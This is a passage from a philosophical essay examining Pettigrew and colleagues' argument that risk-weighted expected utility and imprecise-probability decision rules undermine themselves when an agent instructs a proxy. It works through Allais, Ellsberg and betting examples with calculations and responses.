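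Pettigrew and colleagues get the stronger result by adding a little money to the risky investment's payout, whether or not the company goes bust. If this adds 0.01 to its utility in both cases, the risky investment is worth 1.01, so the agent must pick it. But the instruction to pick it is worth only about 0.9825, so she still wants the broker to pick the safe one. This step requires the agent to be indifferent between the original investments, because someone who can't compare two options may still be unable to compare them after one improves slightly.

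### From Allais to independence

The argument works for any violation of independence, whatever the probabilities and prizes:

1. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers "Y with probability α, otherwise Z" to "X with probability α, otherwise Z".
2. Suppose also that her credence that she will have to choose between X and Y is α, and that otherwise Z will be her only option.
3. A strategy that picks X gives her X with probability α and otherwise Z. A strategy that picks Y gives her Y with probability α and otherwise Z.
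4. She therefore prefers the strategy that picks Y, although her theory requires her to pick X if she faces the choice.

Her uncertainty about which decision lies ahead takes the place of the coin toss that usually decides between the parts of a mixture.

The result follows immediately if both preferences are strict. If the agent instead prefers X to Y but has no preference between the mixtures, the argument needs two further assumptions. The first is that she can rank all her options, so that having no preference means being indifferent. The second, a form of continuity, is that some improvement to Y is large enough to make her prefer the mixture that contains it, but small enough that she still prefers X to the improved Y.

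REU meets both conditions if the risk function is continuous and strictly increasing. It also violates independence somewhere unless r(p) = p for every p, at least when outcomes can take a wide range of utilities. So for every other such risk function, some way of being uncertain about future decisions makes REU strongly self-undermining.

But the same agent's theory can recommend itself in other cases. In the earlier example, a broker had to choose between a sure sum, equally likely to be 1 unit or 2, and a coin toss for 3 units or nothing. An agent with r(p) = p² always takes the sure sum, and she values that strategy at 1.25. She values the next best strategy, tossing only when the sure sum is 1, at about 1.19. She is therefore happy for the broker to use her own rule.

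### Two decisions considered together

Pettigrew's 2022 post *Self-recommending decision theories* contains an example that doesn't rely on the Allais choices. An agent with r(p) = p² will face one of two decisions, which she considers equally likely. The outcomes depend on which of two equally likely states is actual, and the state is independent of which decision she faces.

| Decision | Option | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | REU | EU |
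|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 3 | 6 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| First | B | 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Second | C | 4 | 19 | 7.75 | 11.5 |
| Second | D | 7 | 9 | 7.5 | 8 |

If she makes the decision herself, she picks A or C. As a strategy, this gives her equal chances of 3, 4, 6 and 19, which is worth

3 + (¾)² × 1 + (½)² × 2 + (¼)² × 13 = 4.875

Pettigrew compares this with picking B and D, which is worth 5.125. The other two strategies are easy to add:

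| Strategy | Equally likely utilities | REU |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 3, 4, 6, 19 | 4.875 |
| A and D | 3, 6, 7, 9 | 5.0625 |
| B and C | 2, 4, 8, 19 | 4.8125 |
| B and D | 2, 7, 8, 9 | 5.125 |

When the second decision is considered on its own, C gives a ½ chance of 19, which has a weight of ¼. Getting 19 instead of 9 adds 2.5 to C's value, and getting 4 instead of 7 takes away only 2.25. Before the agent knows which decision she will face, her chance of getting 19 is only ¼, with a weight of 1/16, so the same gain adds just 0.625. If the broker will pick B in the first decision, getting 4 instead of 7 takes away about 0.94, so the agent wants him to pick the safer option, D, in the second.

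In the first decision, she wants him to take more risk than she would. On its own, choosing B over A loses 0.75 in the worse state and gains 0.5 in the better one. If the broker will pick D in the second decision, choosing B still gains 0.5 but loses only about 0.44.

No risk function leads someone to choose both B and D, because picking B over A requires r(½) to be above ⅓, while picking D over C requires it to be below 3/13 (about 0.23). To get both, the agent must therefore give her broker specific instructions rather than find someone with a different attitude to risk. If she has to choose among people who accept REU, she would do best with someone more cautious than herself. A proxy with r(p) = p³, for example, would pick A and D. Someone who maximises expected utility would pick B and C, the strategy the agent likes least.

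Pettigrew thinks it would be unfair to reject REU over this example, because REU might do well enough by its own standards when the agent has more decisions to consider. The same complaint applies to the Allais case, and Pettigrew and colleagues concede that it involves a rather odd way of being uncertain.

### Many possible decisions

Pettigrew therefore calculated what happens when an agent knows very little about the decision ahead. All three versions of his calculation use two states and two options. He mostly compares risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, which make an agent cautious if k is above 1 and risk-seeking if k is below 1.

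In the 2022 post, each option's utility in each state is a whole number from 0 to 22, which gives 23⁴ = 279,841 possible decisions. The agent considers all of these decisions equally likely, and both states equally likely. If her exponent is 2, she would prefer a proxy with an exponent of 1.5. An agent with an exponent of 1.5 would prefer a proxy with 1.4, who would prefer one with 1.3, and so on down to 1.1. Risk-seeking agents also prefer proxies closer to neutral, in steps from 0.5 up to 0.9.

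In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew lets the utilities take any value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and sets the agent's credence in the first state at 0.3. He gives approximate ranges for the proxies she would prefer to someone with her own exponent:

| Her own exponent | Exponents she prefers in a proxy | Does she prefer someone who maximises EU? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Yes |
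| 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.03 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 1.05 to 1.5 | No |
| 2 | 1.2 to 2 | No |

The last column is important for Buchak. Each cautious agent in the table fails the test because she wants a slightly bolder proxy, but she would still prefer a proxy like herself to one who maximises expected utility. The two risk-seeking agents, however, think an expected utility maximiser would do better than they would.

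The 2025 paper covers many more cases. Pettigrew and colleagues vary the credence in the first state from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the exponent from 0.5 to 2 in the same steps, leaving out 1. They draw the four utilities independently from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters. If both parameters are 1, all utilities are equally likely. Larger equal parameters make utilities near the middle more likely, and unequal ones make utilities towards one end more likely. Each parameter takes five values from 1 to 5, so there are 9 × 15 × 25 = 3,375 combinations.

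In every combination, the agent prefers some other strategy to every strategy that follows her version of REU, and someone with the same credences but a different exponent could follow that strategy. So REU is strongly self-undermining throughout the grid, and the agent can always find a better proxy among people who accept REU.

These calculations don't cover every risk function, or decisions with more states and options, and Pettigrew and colleagues say they have no general result about ordinary ways of being uncertain. In 2022 Pettigrew conjectured, but did not prove, that no risk function except r(p) = p passes the test. He also pointed out that if another function did pass, the test would limit which attitudes to risk are permissible rather than refute REU altogether.

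### Setting a price with a risk function

We can work out the case of the bet that pays 1 unit if Paolini wins exactly. The agent's credence in a win is p, and she again thinks every price between 0 and 1 equally likely. If r(p) = p², the bet at price t is worth −t + p² to her, so she buys it herself whenever t is below p².

To find her best instructions, we need only consider telling the broker to buy below some cut-off c. If he skipped a range of low prices and bought at an equally probable range of higher ones, she would gain by swapping them, whether Paolini won or lost. With a cut-off of c, the agent's worst result is a loss of c. Her chances of doing better are as follows:

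- She does better than a loss of y unless Paolini loses and the price is between y and c. The probability of doing better is 1 − (1 − p)(c − y).
- For any x between 0 and 1 − c, she gains more than x if the broker buys and Paolini wins. The probability is pc.
- For any x between 1 − c and 1, she gains more than x only if Paolini wins and the price is below 1 − x. The probability is p(1 − x).

Squaring these probabilities and integrating over the possible results, starting from −c, gives

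REU(cut-off c) = (p² + p − 1)c² − ⅓(p² + 2p − 1)c³

As c rises, this value changes at the rate

c[2(p² + p − 1) − c(p² + 2p − 1)]

The best cut-off is 0 if this rate is negative for every c. Otherwise it is the value of c that makes the expression in square brackets zero. The results for several credences are:

| Credence in a win | She buys below | She wants the broker to buy below | Value of her own cut-off | Value of the best cut-off |
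|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0 (never) | −0.007 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 (never) | −0.014 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 0.732 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.181 | 0.184 |

At any credence up to about 0.618, the agent wants the broker never to buy, even though at a credence of 0.6 she would gladly pay 0.01 for the bet herself. A price below 0.01 has only a 1% chance of coming up, so an instruction to buy at such prices gives her a 0.6% chance of winning. Squaring reduces this to a weight of 0.000036. Her 0.4% chance of losing a little money has a weight of about 0.008, double its probability. The possible win is about 200 times as large as the average loss, but the loss has more than 200 times the weight, so the instruction is worse for her than never buying.

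At high credences, she wants the broker to be bolder than she is. When her credence is 0.9, she would even rather delegate to an expected utility maximiser, who buys at any price below 0.9, because 0.9 is closer to her best cut-off than her own 0.81 is.

In his lecture handout, Pettigrew claims that for every risk function except the neutral one, the agent would prefer a proxy with a different credence or risk function "whatever your credence". This is true in his example, where the credence is ⅓ and r(p) = p², but not in general. With the same risk function and a credence of √3 − 1 (about 0.732), the agent's own cut-off is the best one, so she can't improve on a proxy who shares her credence and risk function.

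The price bets also break the pattern in the earlier calculations, where agents preferred proxies closer to neutral. In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew finds that an agent with a credence of 0.3 and an exponent of 2 would rather have a proxy with an exponent of 2.1. The same holds for various beta distributions over the price. He also tries the risk functions r(p) = pⁿ/(pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ), with a credence of 0.2 and all prices equally likely. With these, agents with n equal to 0.5, 2 or 3 do prefer proxies whose n is closer to 1, the neutral value. So which way an agent wants her proxy to differ depends on her risk function, her credence and the decisions she expects.

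Suppose she considers changing her best instructions only for a narrow range of prices. The change is so unlikely to matter that it hardly affects the weights of her other outcomes, so she can judge it by giving each result a fixed value and taking the average. For r(p) = p², the value of a result x rises with x at a rate equal to twice the probability of getting more than x. That rate is high for losses and low for large gains, as it would be for someone with a concave utility function.

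We can check this at a credence of 0.8 and a price equal to the best cut-off, 0.71. On the new scale, winning the bet adds about 0.33 and losing it subtracts about 1.32. The average gain, 0.8 × 0.33, equals the average loss, 0.2 × 1.32, so the agent is indifferent between buying and not buying at that price. Her best instructions are those of an expected utility maximiser for whom each further unit is worth less than the last, which is how the orthodox theory describes cautious people.

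This reasoning applies whenever the risk function is smooth and the agent spreads her credence so widely that she gives no single decision a positive probability. Her best strategy must then maximise expected utility for some set of utilities. Choosing by REU can't do this across all decisions with two states and two options unless r(p) = p. REU trades an option's worse outcome against its better one at a rate that changes only when the outcomes swap places, whereas with a concave utility function the rate changes as the amounts change. This sketch of a proof suggests that Pettigrew's conjecture is true for smooth risk functions and very wide uncertainty. The price bets are an exception because they differ only in price, so the two rules can agree on every bet if they have the same cut-off.

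### Maximin, Hurwicz and weighted-linear utility

Announcing Pettigrew's lecture in *John Locke Lectures*, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (2025) claimed that every theory except expected utility is a suboptimal guide by its own standards. The handout's conclusions are more moderate, and maximin is a clear exception to the claim.

Pettigrew proved in his 2022 post that maximin recommends itself for any set of possible decisions. In the decision where a strategy that follows maximin gets its worst result, it picks an option whose worst outcome is as good as possible. Any rival strategy must choose from the same options in that decision, so its worst result can't be better.

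The argument from independence doesn't apply to maximin, because maximin is not continuous. A maximin agent prefers 1 unit for certain to a coin toss for 3 units or nothing. If we mix each option with a chance of getting nothing, she is indifferent between the mixtures, because the worst outcome of both is nothing. Adding a little to both outcomes of the toss doesn't break the tie, since she could still get nothing from the other part of the mixture. So no improvement to the toss makes her prefer the mixture containing it, as the argument requires.

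Passing the test this way is not very impressive. If the agent might face a decision where every option gives her nothing, then every strategy has a worst result of 0. Maximin then permits all of them, including one that always takes the coin toss over the sure unit.

Maximin still passes the test when Pettigrew adds a clause forbidding any option that is sometimes worse than an alternative and never better. If one strategy is sometimes worse than another and never better, then in some particular decision its pick is also sometimes worse than the other's and never better, and the clause already forbids that pick. But maximin still permits many strategies that don't follow it.

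In the draft, the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes, passes given Pettigrew's assumption that an option may have any utilities between 0 and 1. Whatever strategy the agent adopts, she might then face a decision where every option gives her almost 0, or one where every option gives her almost 1. All strategies therefore have the same value, λ, which is the weight on the best outcome, so the criterion alone can't forbid any of them. The extra clause again excludes only strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

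With fewer possible decisions, the Hurwicz criterion can fail to recommend itself. Suppose λ, the weight on the best outcome, is ¼, and the agent will either face the choice between the safe and risky investments or get nothing. She values the safe investment at 1 and the risky one at 0.5, so she would choose the safe one herself. But when she instructs the broker in advance, she values the instruction to choose the safe investment at ¼ × 1 = 0.25 and the instruction to choose the risky one at ¼ × 2 = 0.5. The worst outcome under either instruction is getting nothing, so only the best outcomes differ, and she wants the broker to take the risk.

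The opposite can also happen. Suppose λ is ½ and the agent will face one of two situations. In one, she chooses between a risky option that yields 0 or 10, depending on the state, and a safe option that always yields 4. In the other, her only option yields 2 or 10. Faced with the choice, she values the risky option at 5 and the safe one at 4, so she would pick the risky one. But when she instructs the broker in advance, she might get 10 whatever she tells him, so her instructions can improve only her worst possible result. That result is 0 if she tells him to pick the risky option and 2 if she tells him to pick the safe one, so she values the first instruction at 5 and the second at 6. The Hurwicz criterion is therefore only "sometimes" strongly self-recommending, as stated in the handout.

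In the handout, Pettigrew also says that weighted-linear utility is sometimes strongly self-undermining. The agent with weights of 12, 1 and 1 is an example, since she would pick the safe investment herself but wants her broker to pick the risky one. This happens even though her preferences satisfy betweenness, because her strategies mix each investment with a third outcome, getting nothing, and her preferences over such mixtures violate independence.

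Some weighted-linear agents always pass. The earlier agent with weights 3, 1.8 and 1 ranks gambles exactly as an expected utility maximiser with different utilities would. She ranks strategies the same way, so she never wants her broker to depart from her own choices.

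## Not knowing which permitted option one will pick

So far the agent has known what each picking strategy would do and been unsure only about the state of the world and the decision she will face. But when her theory permits several options in a decision, she may also be unsure which one she will pick.

### Ties

Expected utility theory permits more than one option only when they tie for the highest expected utility. An agent who is 60% confident that Paolini will win is indifferent about paying 0.6 units for a bet that pays 1 unit if Paolini wins. Buying, declining and tossing a coin to decide all have an expected utility of 0, provided the coin toss is independent of the match. In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew shows that expected utility theory passes the test whatever the agent believes about how she will break ties.

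Ties cause more trouble under REU, because a random choice between two equally good options can be worth less than either option. Consider again the investor with r(p) = p² for whom £5 million has a utility of 1.21, so that the safe and risky investments are both worth 1. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between them, she has a 1/22 chance of 0, a ½ chance of 1 and a 10/22 chance of 1.21. This is worth (21/22)² × 1 + (10/22)² × 0.21, or about 0.95, so she would pay to have the choice settled even though she doesn't mind which investment she gets.

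As before, slightly improving one of the investments breaks the tie. But this may not help an agent who can't compare her options, as is usually the case when her beliefs are imprecise.

### Belief as a set of probabilities

Suppose the agent knows little about tennis, and no credence between 0.2 and 0.6 that Paolini will win seems to her better supported than any other in that range. Some philosophers represent her beliefs by a credal set, which here contains all of these credences. On one reading, her credence is indeterminate, and only what is true of every member of the set is definitely true of her. She can't say whether the bet is worth paying 0.4 for, and she still can't say if the price drops to 0.39.

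It isn't obvious how she should choose. According to *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, Adam Elga and others have argued that no plausible decision theory is compatible with credal sets. Three rules are prominent:

- **Γ-maximin** ranks each option by the lowest expected utility that any credence in the set gives it.
- **E-admissibility** permits an option if at least one credence in the set gives it the highest expected utility.
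- **Maximality** forbids an option only if some one alternative has a higher expected utility by every credence in the set.

As Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out, all three rules agree with expected utility theory when the set of credences has only one member. E-admissibility and Maximality also agree with each other when there are two options, but not always when there are three. Suppose the agent can choose 10 units if Paolini wins, 10 if she loses, or 4.5 for sure. At any credence, one of the bets is worth at least 5, so E-admissibility forbids choosing the 4.5. But the bet on a win is worth only 2 at a credence of 0.2 in a win, and the bet on a loss is worth only 4 at a credence of 0.6 in a win. Neither bet is better than 4.5 at every credence in the set, so Maximality permits choosing the 4.5.

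### The Ellsberg urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that does for imprecise belief what Allais's lottery does for risk. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. Pettigrew and colleagues use these two decisions:

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1E | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| 1F | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| 2E | £11 | £1 | £11 |
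| 2F | £0 | £10 | £10 |

People often choose 1E over 1F and 2F over 2E, apparently because they know the chances of winning £10 with 1E and 2F. Pettigrew and colleagues add £1 to every outcome of 1F and 2E, assuming that people would pay a little to avoid those options. For someone who values each pound equally, no single credence in black justifies both choices, because the first requires a credence of at most 7/30 and the second requires at least 13/30.

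Suppose the agent's credal set allows any credence in black from 0 to ⅔. In the first choice, the lowest expected utility is 3.33 for 1E and 1 for 1F. In the second, it is 4.33 for 2E and 6.67 for 2F. Γ-maximin therefore requires 1E and 2F. E-admissibility and Maximality permit every option.

Now suppose she must instruct her broker while she thinks the two decisions are equally likely. The table shows each strategy's average result for each colour and its lowest expected utility.

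| Strategy | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1E and 2F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1F and 2E | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1E and 2E | 10.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.83 |
| 1F and 2F | 0.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 3.83 |

Under Γ-maximin, she should instruct the broker to pick 1F and 2E, the opposite of what she would pick herself. Only one strategy follows the theory in this case, and the theory forbids it, so Γ-maximin is strongly self-undermining. Pettigrew and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they say in the abstract of their 2025 paper that popular rules for imprecise probabilities "never straightforwardly undermine themselves", though their introduction describes Γ-maximin correctly. Pettigrew's lecture handout also understates the result by listing the theory as only weakly self-undermining.

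Γ-maximin forbids its own strategy only when the agent's credence that she will face the first decision is between 35% and 65%. Outside that range, the uncertainty about black doesn't cancel out enough to make 1F and 2E look safer.

### A price she can't judge

In the Paolini example, the agent is offered a bet that pays 1 unit if Paolini wins, and she again thinks every price between 0 and 1 equally likely. If her credences in a win range from 0.2 to 0.6, the more permissive theories, E-admissibility and Maximality, require her to buy below 0.2 and decline above 0.6. Between those prices, they permit either choice.

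She might toss a fair coin whenever the price falls in that range. Alternatively, she could act as if her credence were 0.4, the midpoint, and buy at every price below it. Here are the expected utilities of both strategies by three of the credences in her set, along with the best that each credence allows:

| Credence in a win | Buy below that credence | Buy below 0.4 | Toss a coin between 0.2 and 0.6 |
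|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The coin is worse than the midpoint by 0.02 in every row. Both strategies give her a 20% chance of buying at a price in the disputed range, and she is equally likely to win the bet either way. But she pays 0.4 on average with the coin and 0.3 with the midpoint, because with the midpoint she buys only in the cheaper half of the range. The whole difference is therefore a saving of 0.1 with a probability of 20%, or 0.02 on average. For credences from p to q, the midpoint saves her (q − p)/4 with a probability of (q − p)/2, or (q − p)²/8 on average.

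Since the midpoint does better than the coin on every credence in the set, both E-admissibility and Maximality forbid tossing the coin, although they permit every choice the toss could lead to. A biased coin does no better, because if it would have her buy a quarter of the time, she can instead buy at the lowest quarter of the disputed prices. If she has no coin but doesn't know what she will pick, and thinks buying and declining equally likely at each of these prices, her prospects are the same as with a fair coin.

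Γ-maximin recommends itself here. An agent who follows it buys only at prices below 0.2. Any strategy for buying bets on a win has its lowest expected utility at her lowest credence, so no other strategy has a better worst case. This changes if the bookmaker is equally likely to offer a bet on Paolini winning or a bet on Paolini losing. The agent would buy the bet on losing only below 0.4, and her two cut-offs together have a lowest expected utility of 0.09. Buying either bet below 0.5 has an expected utility of 0.125 whatever the credence, so Γ-maximin again forbids its own strategy.

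### Which strategies each theory forbids

Pettigrew and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. Suppose every credence function in the agent's set treats the state of the world as independent of the decision she will face. Then E-admissibility permits a strategy exactly when it maximises expected utility according to a single function in that set, leaving aside decisions she is certain not to face. All these strategies follow E-admissibility, so the theory always permits at least one strategy that follows it. But it usually forbids others, such as picking 1E and 2F in the urn example, so it is weakly self-undermining.

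Maximality permits everything that E-admissibility permits, and sometimes more. For example, if the agent's credence that she will face the first urn decision is only 10%, E-admissibility still forbids picking 1E and 2F, but Maximality permits all four strategies. To get a general result, Pettigrew and colleagues assume that the agent has precise credences about which decision she will face, spread over so wide a range of decisions that two options almost never tie for the highest expected utility. The price bets meet this condition.

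The proof adapts a theorem of Abraham Wald's. Given those assumptions, if a strategy doesn't maximise expected utility by any single credence function, some other strategy does better on average in every state of the world. That other strategy then has higher expected utility by every credence function in the agent's set, so Maximality forbids the original one. Γ-maximin forbids it too, because it never permits anything that Maximality forbids.

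These results are milder than Pettigrew's earlier ones. He first raised the question in *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022), and in the 2023 draft he tested six rules on decisions with two states and two options. Only one rule, maximising expected utility with the midpoint credence, passed in general. He concluded that nearly all theories for credal sets undermine themselves.

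In that test, an agent whose theory permitted both options took whichever one a tie-breaker named, regardless of what the options were like, so the midpoint credence unsurprisingly did better. Someone who uses the midpoint credence never picks an option that E-admissibility forbids, so the draft had compared a bad way of following E-admissibility with a good one. Once Pettigrew and colleagues evaluate picking strategies separately, the stronger charge against E-admissibility and Maximality no longer holds. It still holds against Γ-maximin, which usually permits only one option.

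### Imprecise beliefs about one's own picks

A defender of credal sets may object that an agent with no precise credence about the result of a tennis match need not have one about which option she will pick when her theory permits several. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore consider representing her future picks by a set of strategies.

What these theories forbid depends on when a credence function ranks one set of strategies above another. If every strategy in the higher set must be better than every strategy in the lower, the theories forbid very little, and E-admissibility permits an agent to leave open every strategy that follows it. Pettigrew and colleagues prefer a weaker condition, on which every strategy in the higher set must be at least as good as every strategy in the lower, and at least one in the lower set must be worse than all those in the higher. Every credence function in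 the agent's set then ranks maximising expected utility with that function above leaving several cut-offs open, so E-admissibility forbids leaving them open.

Maximality doesn't rule out her choice, because no single alternative is better on both credences. With a credence of 0.2 she should buy at prices below 0.2, and with a credence of 0.6 she should buy at prices below 0.6.

Pettigrew and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could pick imprecisely, except perhaps by tossing a coin of unknown bias. They warn that even then the agent must not learn too much about the coin. In the price example, learning only that its chance of telling her to buy is between ¼ and ¾ is already too much, because every credence in her set then favours the midpoint over tossing the coin, and so Maximality forbids the toss.

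When an agent's theory leaves several options open, she could instead consult an expert or gather more evidence. But as Pettigrew and colleagues reply, these are also options in the original decision, so the theory should have evaluated them with the rest.

### What coordination is worth

E-admissibility therefore requires the agent to coordinate her picks across decisions, most of which she will never face. In the price example, coordinating gets her the same chance of winning for less money. In the urn example, if the two decisions are equally likely, it raises her average result from £5 to £6 whichever ball is drawn.

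Another of Pettigrew and colleagues' examples is less convincing. We can fill it in with a credal set that contains two credences in some proposition X, 0.4 and 0.6. The agent is equally likely to face either of two decisions. In the first, she can take £10 for sure or a bet that pays £20 if X is false. In the second, she can also take £10 for sure, but the bet pays £20 if X is true. E-admissibility permits every option in both decisions, but it forbids the plan of taking the £10 whichever decision she faces. By the credence of 0.6, the best plan is to take the £10 in the first decision and bet on X in the second, which is worth £11 on average. By the credence of 0.4, the best plan is the reverse, which is also worth £11.

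However, each of these strategies is worth only £9 by the other credence, so it is hard to see why she must give up a guaranteed £10 for one of them. Maximality lets her keep the £10, since it requires coordination only when some strategy is better by every credence in the set. E-admissibility would also let her keep it if her set included 0.5, because all four strategies are worth the same by that credence.

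An agent who coordinates as E-admissibility requires looks very much like an expected utility maximiser who was free to choose her credence. Many philosophers accept permissivism, the view that evidence can permit more than one precise credence, and Pettigrew says in his handout that planning and then keeping to the plan amounts to a version of it. The resemblance continues when she learns something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard assumption is that she conditionalises every function in her set. If her plan covers what she might learn about the world from being offered a particular choice, E-admissibility requires her to use the same function throughout, updated on the new evidence.

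Pettigrew and colleagues answer that her attitudes still differ. Someone with a credence of 0.4 thinks the bet on Paolini is a bargain at 0.35, while the agent with a credal set thinks neither buying nor declining is better, even if her plan tells her to buy. If she never made a plan, or abandons it, E-admissibility also lets her decline at 0.35, whereas expected utility theory with a credence of 0.4 requires her to buy. But if she makes a plan and keeps to it, nobody could tell from her choices that her beliefs were imprecise.

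## Whether failing the test makes a theory irrational

Under REU, the Allais investor should pick the risky investment if she makes the choice herself, but tell her broker to pick the safe one. She might reply that this is odd but she can live with it. Pettigrew and colleagues think it shows that her theory is false, and they give two arguments.

One argument starts by supposing that a self-undermining theory is correct:

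1. If the theory is correct, whatever it forbids is irrational.
2. The theory forbids picking options as it recommends.
3. So it is irrational to pick options as the correct theory recommends.
4. But it can't be irrational to pick options as the correct theory of rational choice recommends.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the theory isn't correct. A correct theory could be too slow or difficult to use, but that isn't an objection to Step 4, because the test excludes such difficulties.

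The other argument concerns conflicting advice. Suppose the broker is away and the agent has to pick for herself. According to REU, she should take the risky investment, but if she could have settled in advance how she would pick, she should have settled on the safe one. Pettigrew and colleagues conclude that if REU were correct, rationality would require her to adopt a strategy that leads to an irrational pick.

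People often have good reason to restrict their future choices. Ulysses told his sailors to bind him to the mast because the Sirens' song would change what he wanted or cloud his judgement. The investor, by contrast, expects her utilities, her risk function and her opinion of the company to stay the same, and she expects to reason perfectly. In Newcomb's problem, an agent commits herself to taking one box because this affects what the predictor puts in it, but the investor's instructions have no effect on whether the choice arises or on what the investments pay. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore think that wanting to restrict one's future choices counts against a theory only when no such reason explains it.

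### How the test differs from a sure-loss argument

The tennis bets showed that a cautious agent can miss a sure gain by declining two bets in a row. In his lecture handout, Pettigrew lists the standard replies to such arguments and claims that his test avoids three of them.

Schick replied that there may be no commodity whose utility adds up from one bet to the next. The test needs no such commodity, because the agent will face only one decision and gets the utility of a single option. Another reply, which Pettigrew credits to Teddy Seidenfeld, is that a theory is at fault only if it requires a sure loss, not if it merely permits one. This helps theories for imprecise beliefs, which often permit an agent to avoid the loss. But the test concerns what a theory forbids, and a strongly self-undermining theory forbids every strategy that follows it.

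The remaining reply was that a person's successive selves can together suffer a sure loss without any of them being irrational. In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew answers that his test doesn't need a series of decisions, since a theory can fail it even when the agent will make only one. He also calls the test an internal critique, because it uses the agent's own theory to rank the strategies.

The answer about successive selves seems too quick. The agent may face only one decision about investments, but she evaluates her options both before and after she learns whether she will face it. Someone who accepts Buchak's time-slice view can say that the earlier and later selves disagree, as two people in different positions might. Their disagreement is also milder than in Briggs's case, where both selves would have liked to take the bonus and then the sure million. Here the earlier self prefers the safe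 investment and the later self prefers the risky one. Neither strategy is better in every state, since the risky one pays £4 million more if the choice arises and the company survives.

### Limiting the theory, changing the updating, denying the uncertainty

The paper by Pettigrew and colleagues appeared online in October 2025, according to the University of Bristol's record, and neither Buchak nor anyone else seems to have published a reply yet. Defences of REU therefore have to come from the paper itself and from what Buchak and others have written about related objections.

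A defender could say that REU covers only first-order choices, such as which shares to buy, and not choices between strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that its supporters present it as a theory of every decision for which an agent has credences and utilities. As the investor's case showed, the formula gives the same value to an instruction to a broker and a lottery ticket with the same prizes and chances. If REU applies to Allais's lottery, the defender needs to explain why it stops applying when a broker is involved. The restriction would also exclude choices between strategies such as writing a will or appointing a trustee, which a theory of rational choice ought to cover.

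The conflict also depends on how the agent updates. She thinks the choice arising is independent of the company going bust, so if she conditionalises, she still gives the company a 1/11 chance of going bust when she learns that the choice has arisen. A defender could reject conditionalising and let her adopt whatever credence makes her later pick match her best strategy. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that this would remove the conflict, and that several arguments for conditionalising assume expected utility theory, but they call rejecting it "a significant bullet to bite".

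With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the agent picks the safe investment only if her credence that the company will survive is below about 0.71. To pick it when she learns that the choice has arisen, she must raise her credence that the company will go bust from 9% to more than 29%. But if she would have received nothing had the choice not arisen, her best strategy picks the risky investment, and her credence that the company will go bust must stay below 29% after the same news. Her opinion of the company would then depend on what she would have received in a situation that didn't occur. The earlier pair of decisions, in which her best strategy was to pick B and D, is stranger still. She considers the two states equally likely. When she learns which decision she faces, her credence in the second state must rise above 0.58 if it is the first decision and fall below 0.48 if it is the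 second, although she thinks that which decision she faces is no evidence about the state.

A more modest defence is that the troublesome kind of uncertainty is rare, or at least that a particular agent need not have it. Few people are 11% confident that they will face exactly this choice and otherwise certain of receiving a million. Pettigrew and colleagues compare this defence with a reply to Dutch book arguments, which describe sets of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. The reply is that the agent may think she will never meet a bookmaker who offers them. Supporters of these arguments usually answer that the bookmaker only illustrates an inconsistency already in her preferences. One could answer the modest defence in the same way, but Pettigrew rejected this answer for Dutch books in 2020, arguing that the mere existence of such bets doesn't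 show that the agent is irrational.

This is why he and his colleagues tested REU with so many different ways of being uncertain. It failed every time, but they have no general result. They point out that no result could show failure for every way of being uncertain, since a theory always passes when the agent knows which decision she will face.

How much rarity matters depends on the objection. Buchak's theory is about what is rational for anyone, whatever her credences, so if the argument from correctness is sound, a single possible agent for whom REU undermines itself is enough to refute the theory. The number of such agents doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. Rarity does matter to the practical complaint that an agent who follows REU does badly by her own standards, but so does the size of the loss. On a scale where a million pounds has utility 1, the investor would give up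 at most 0.0099 to have her broker choose.

### Keeping to the strategy

The agent can avoid the conflict by choosing the strategy with the highest REU and keeping to it. She uses REU once, to rank strategies, and not again to rank the options she later faces. If we understand the theory in this resolute way, it permits the strategies that follow it and gives no second piece of advice when the choice arises. Pettigrew and colleagues don't include this among the defences of REU that they answer, and the handout mentions it only for imprecise beliefs.

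But the defence changes what REU recommends in a single choice. Suppose Ann and Beth both have r(p) = p² and value each additional unit equally. Each has a ½ chance of having to choose between a sure unit and a fair coin toss for three units or nothing. If the choice doesn't arise, Ann will receive 10 units and Beth nothing.

| | Plan to take the sure unit | Plan to take the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3.25 | 3.44 |
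| Beth | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Ann plans to toss the coin and Beth plans to take the unit. Suppose the choice arises for both. They have the same options, credences, utilities and risk function, and neither can still get the outcome she would have had if the choice hadn't arisen. If both are resolute, Ann tosses and Beth takes the unit. This difference comes entirely from the 10 units that Ann might have received, not from REU or anything else about their present situation.

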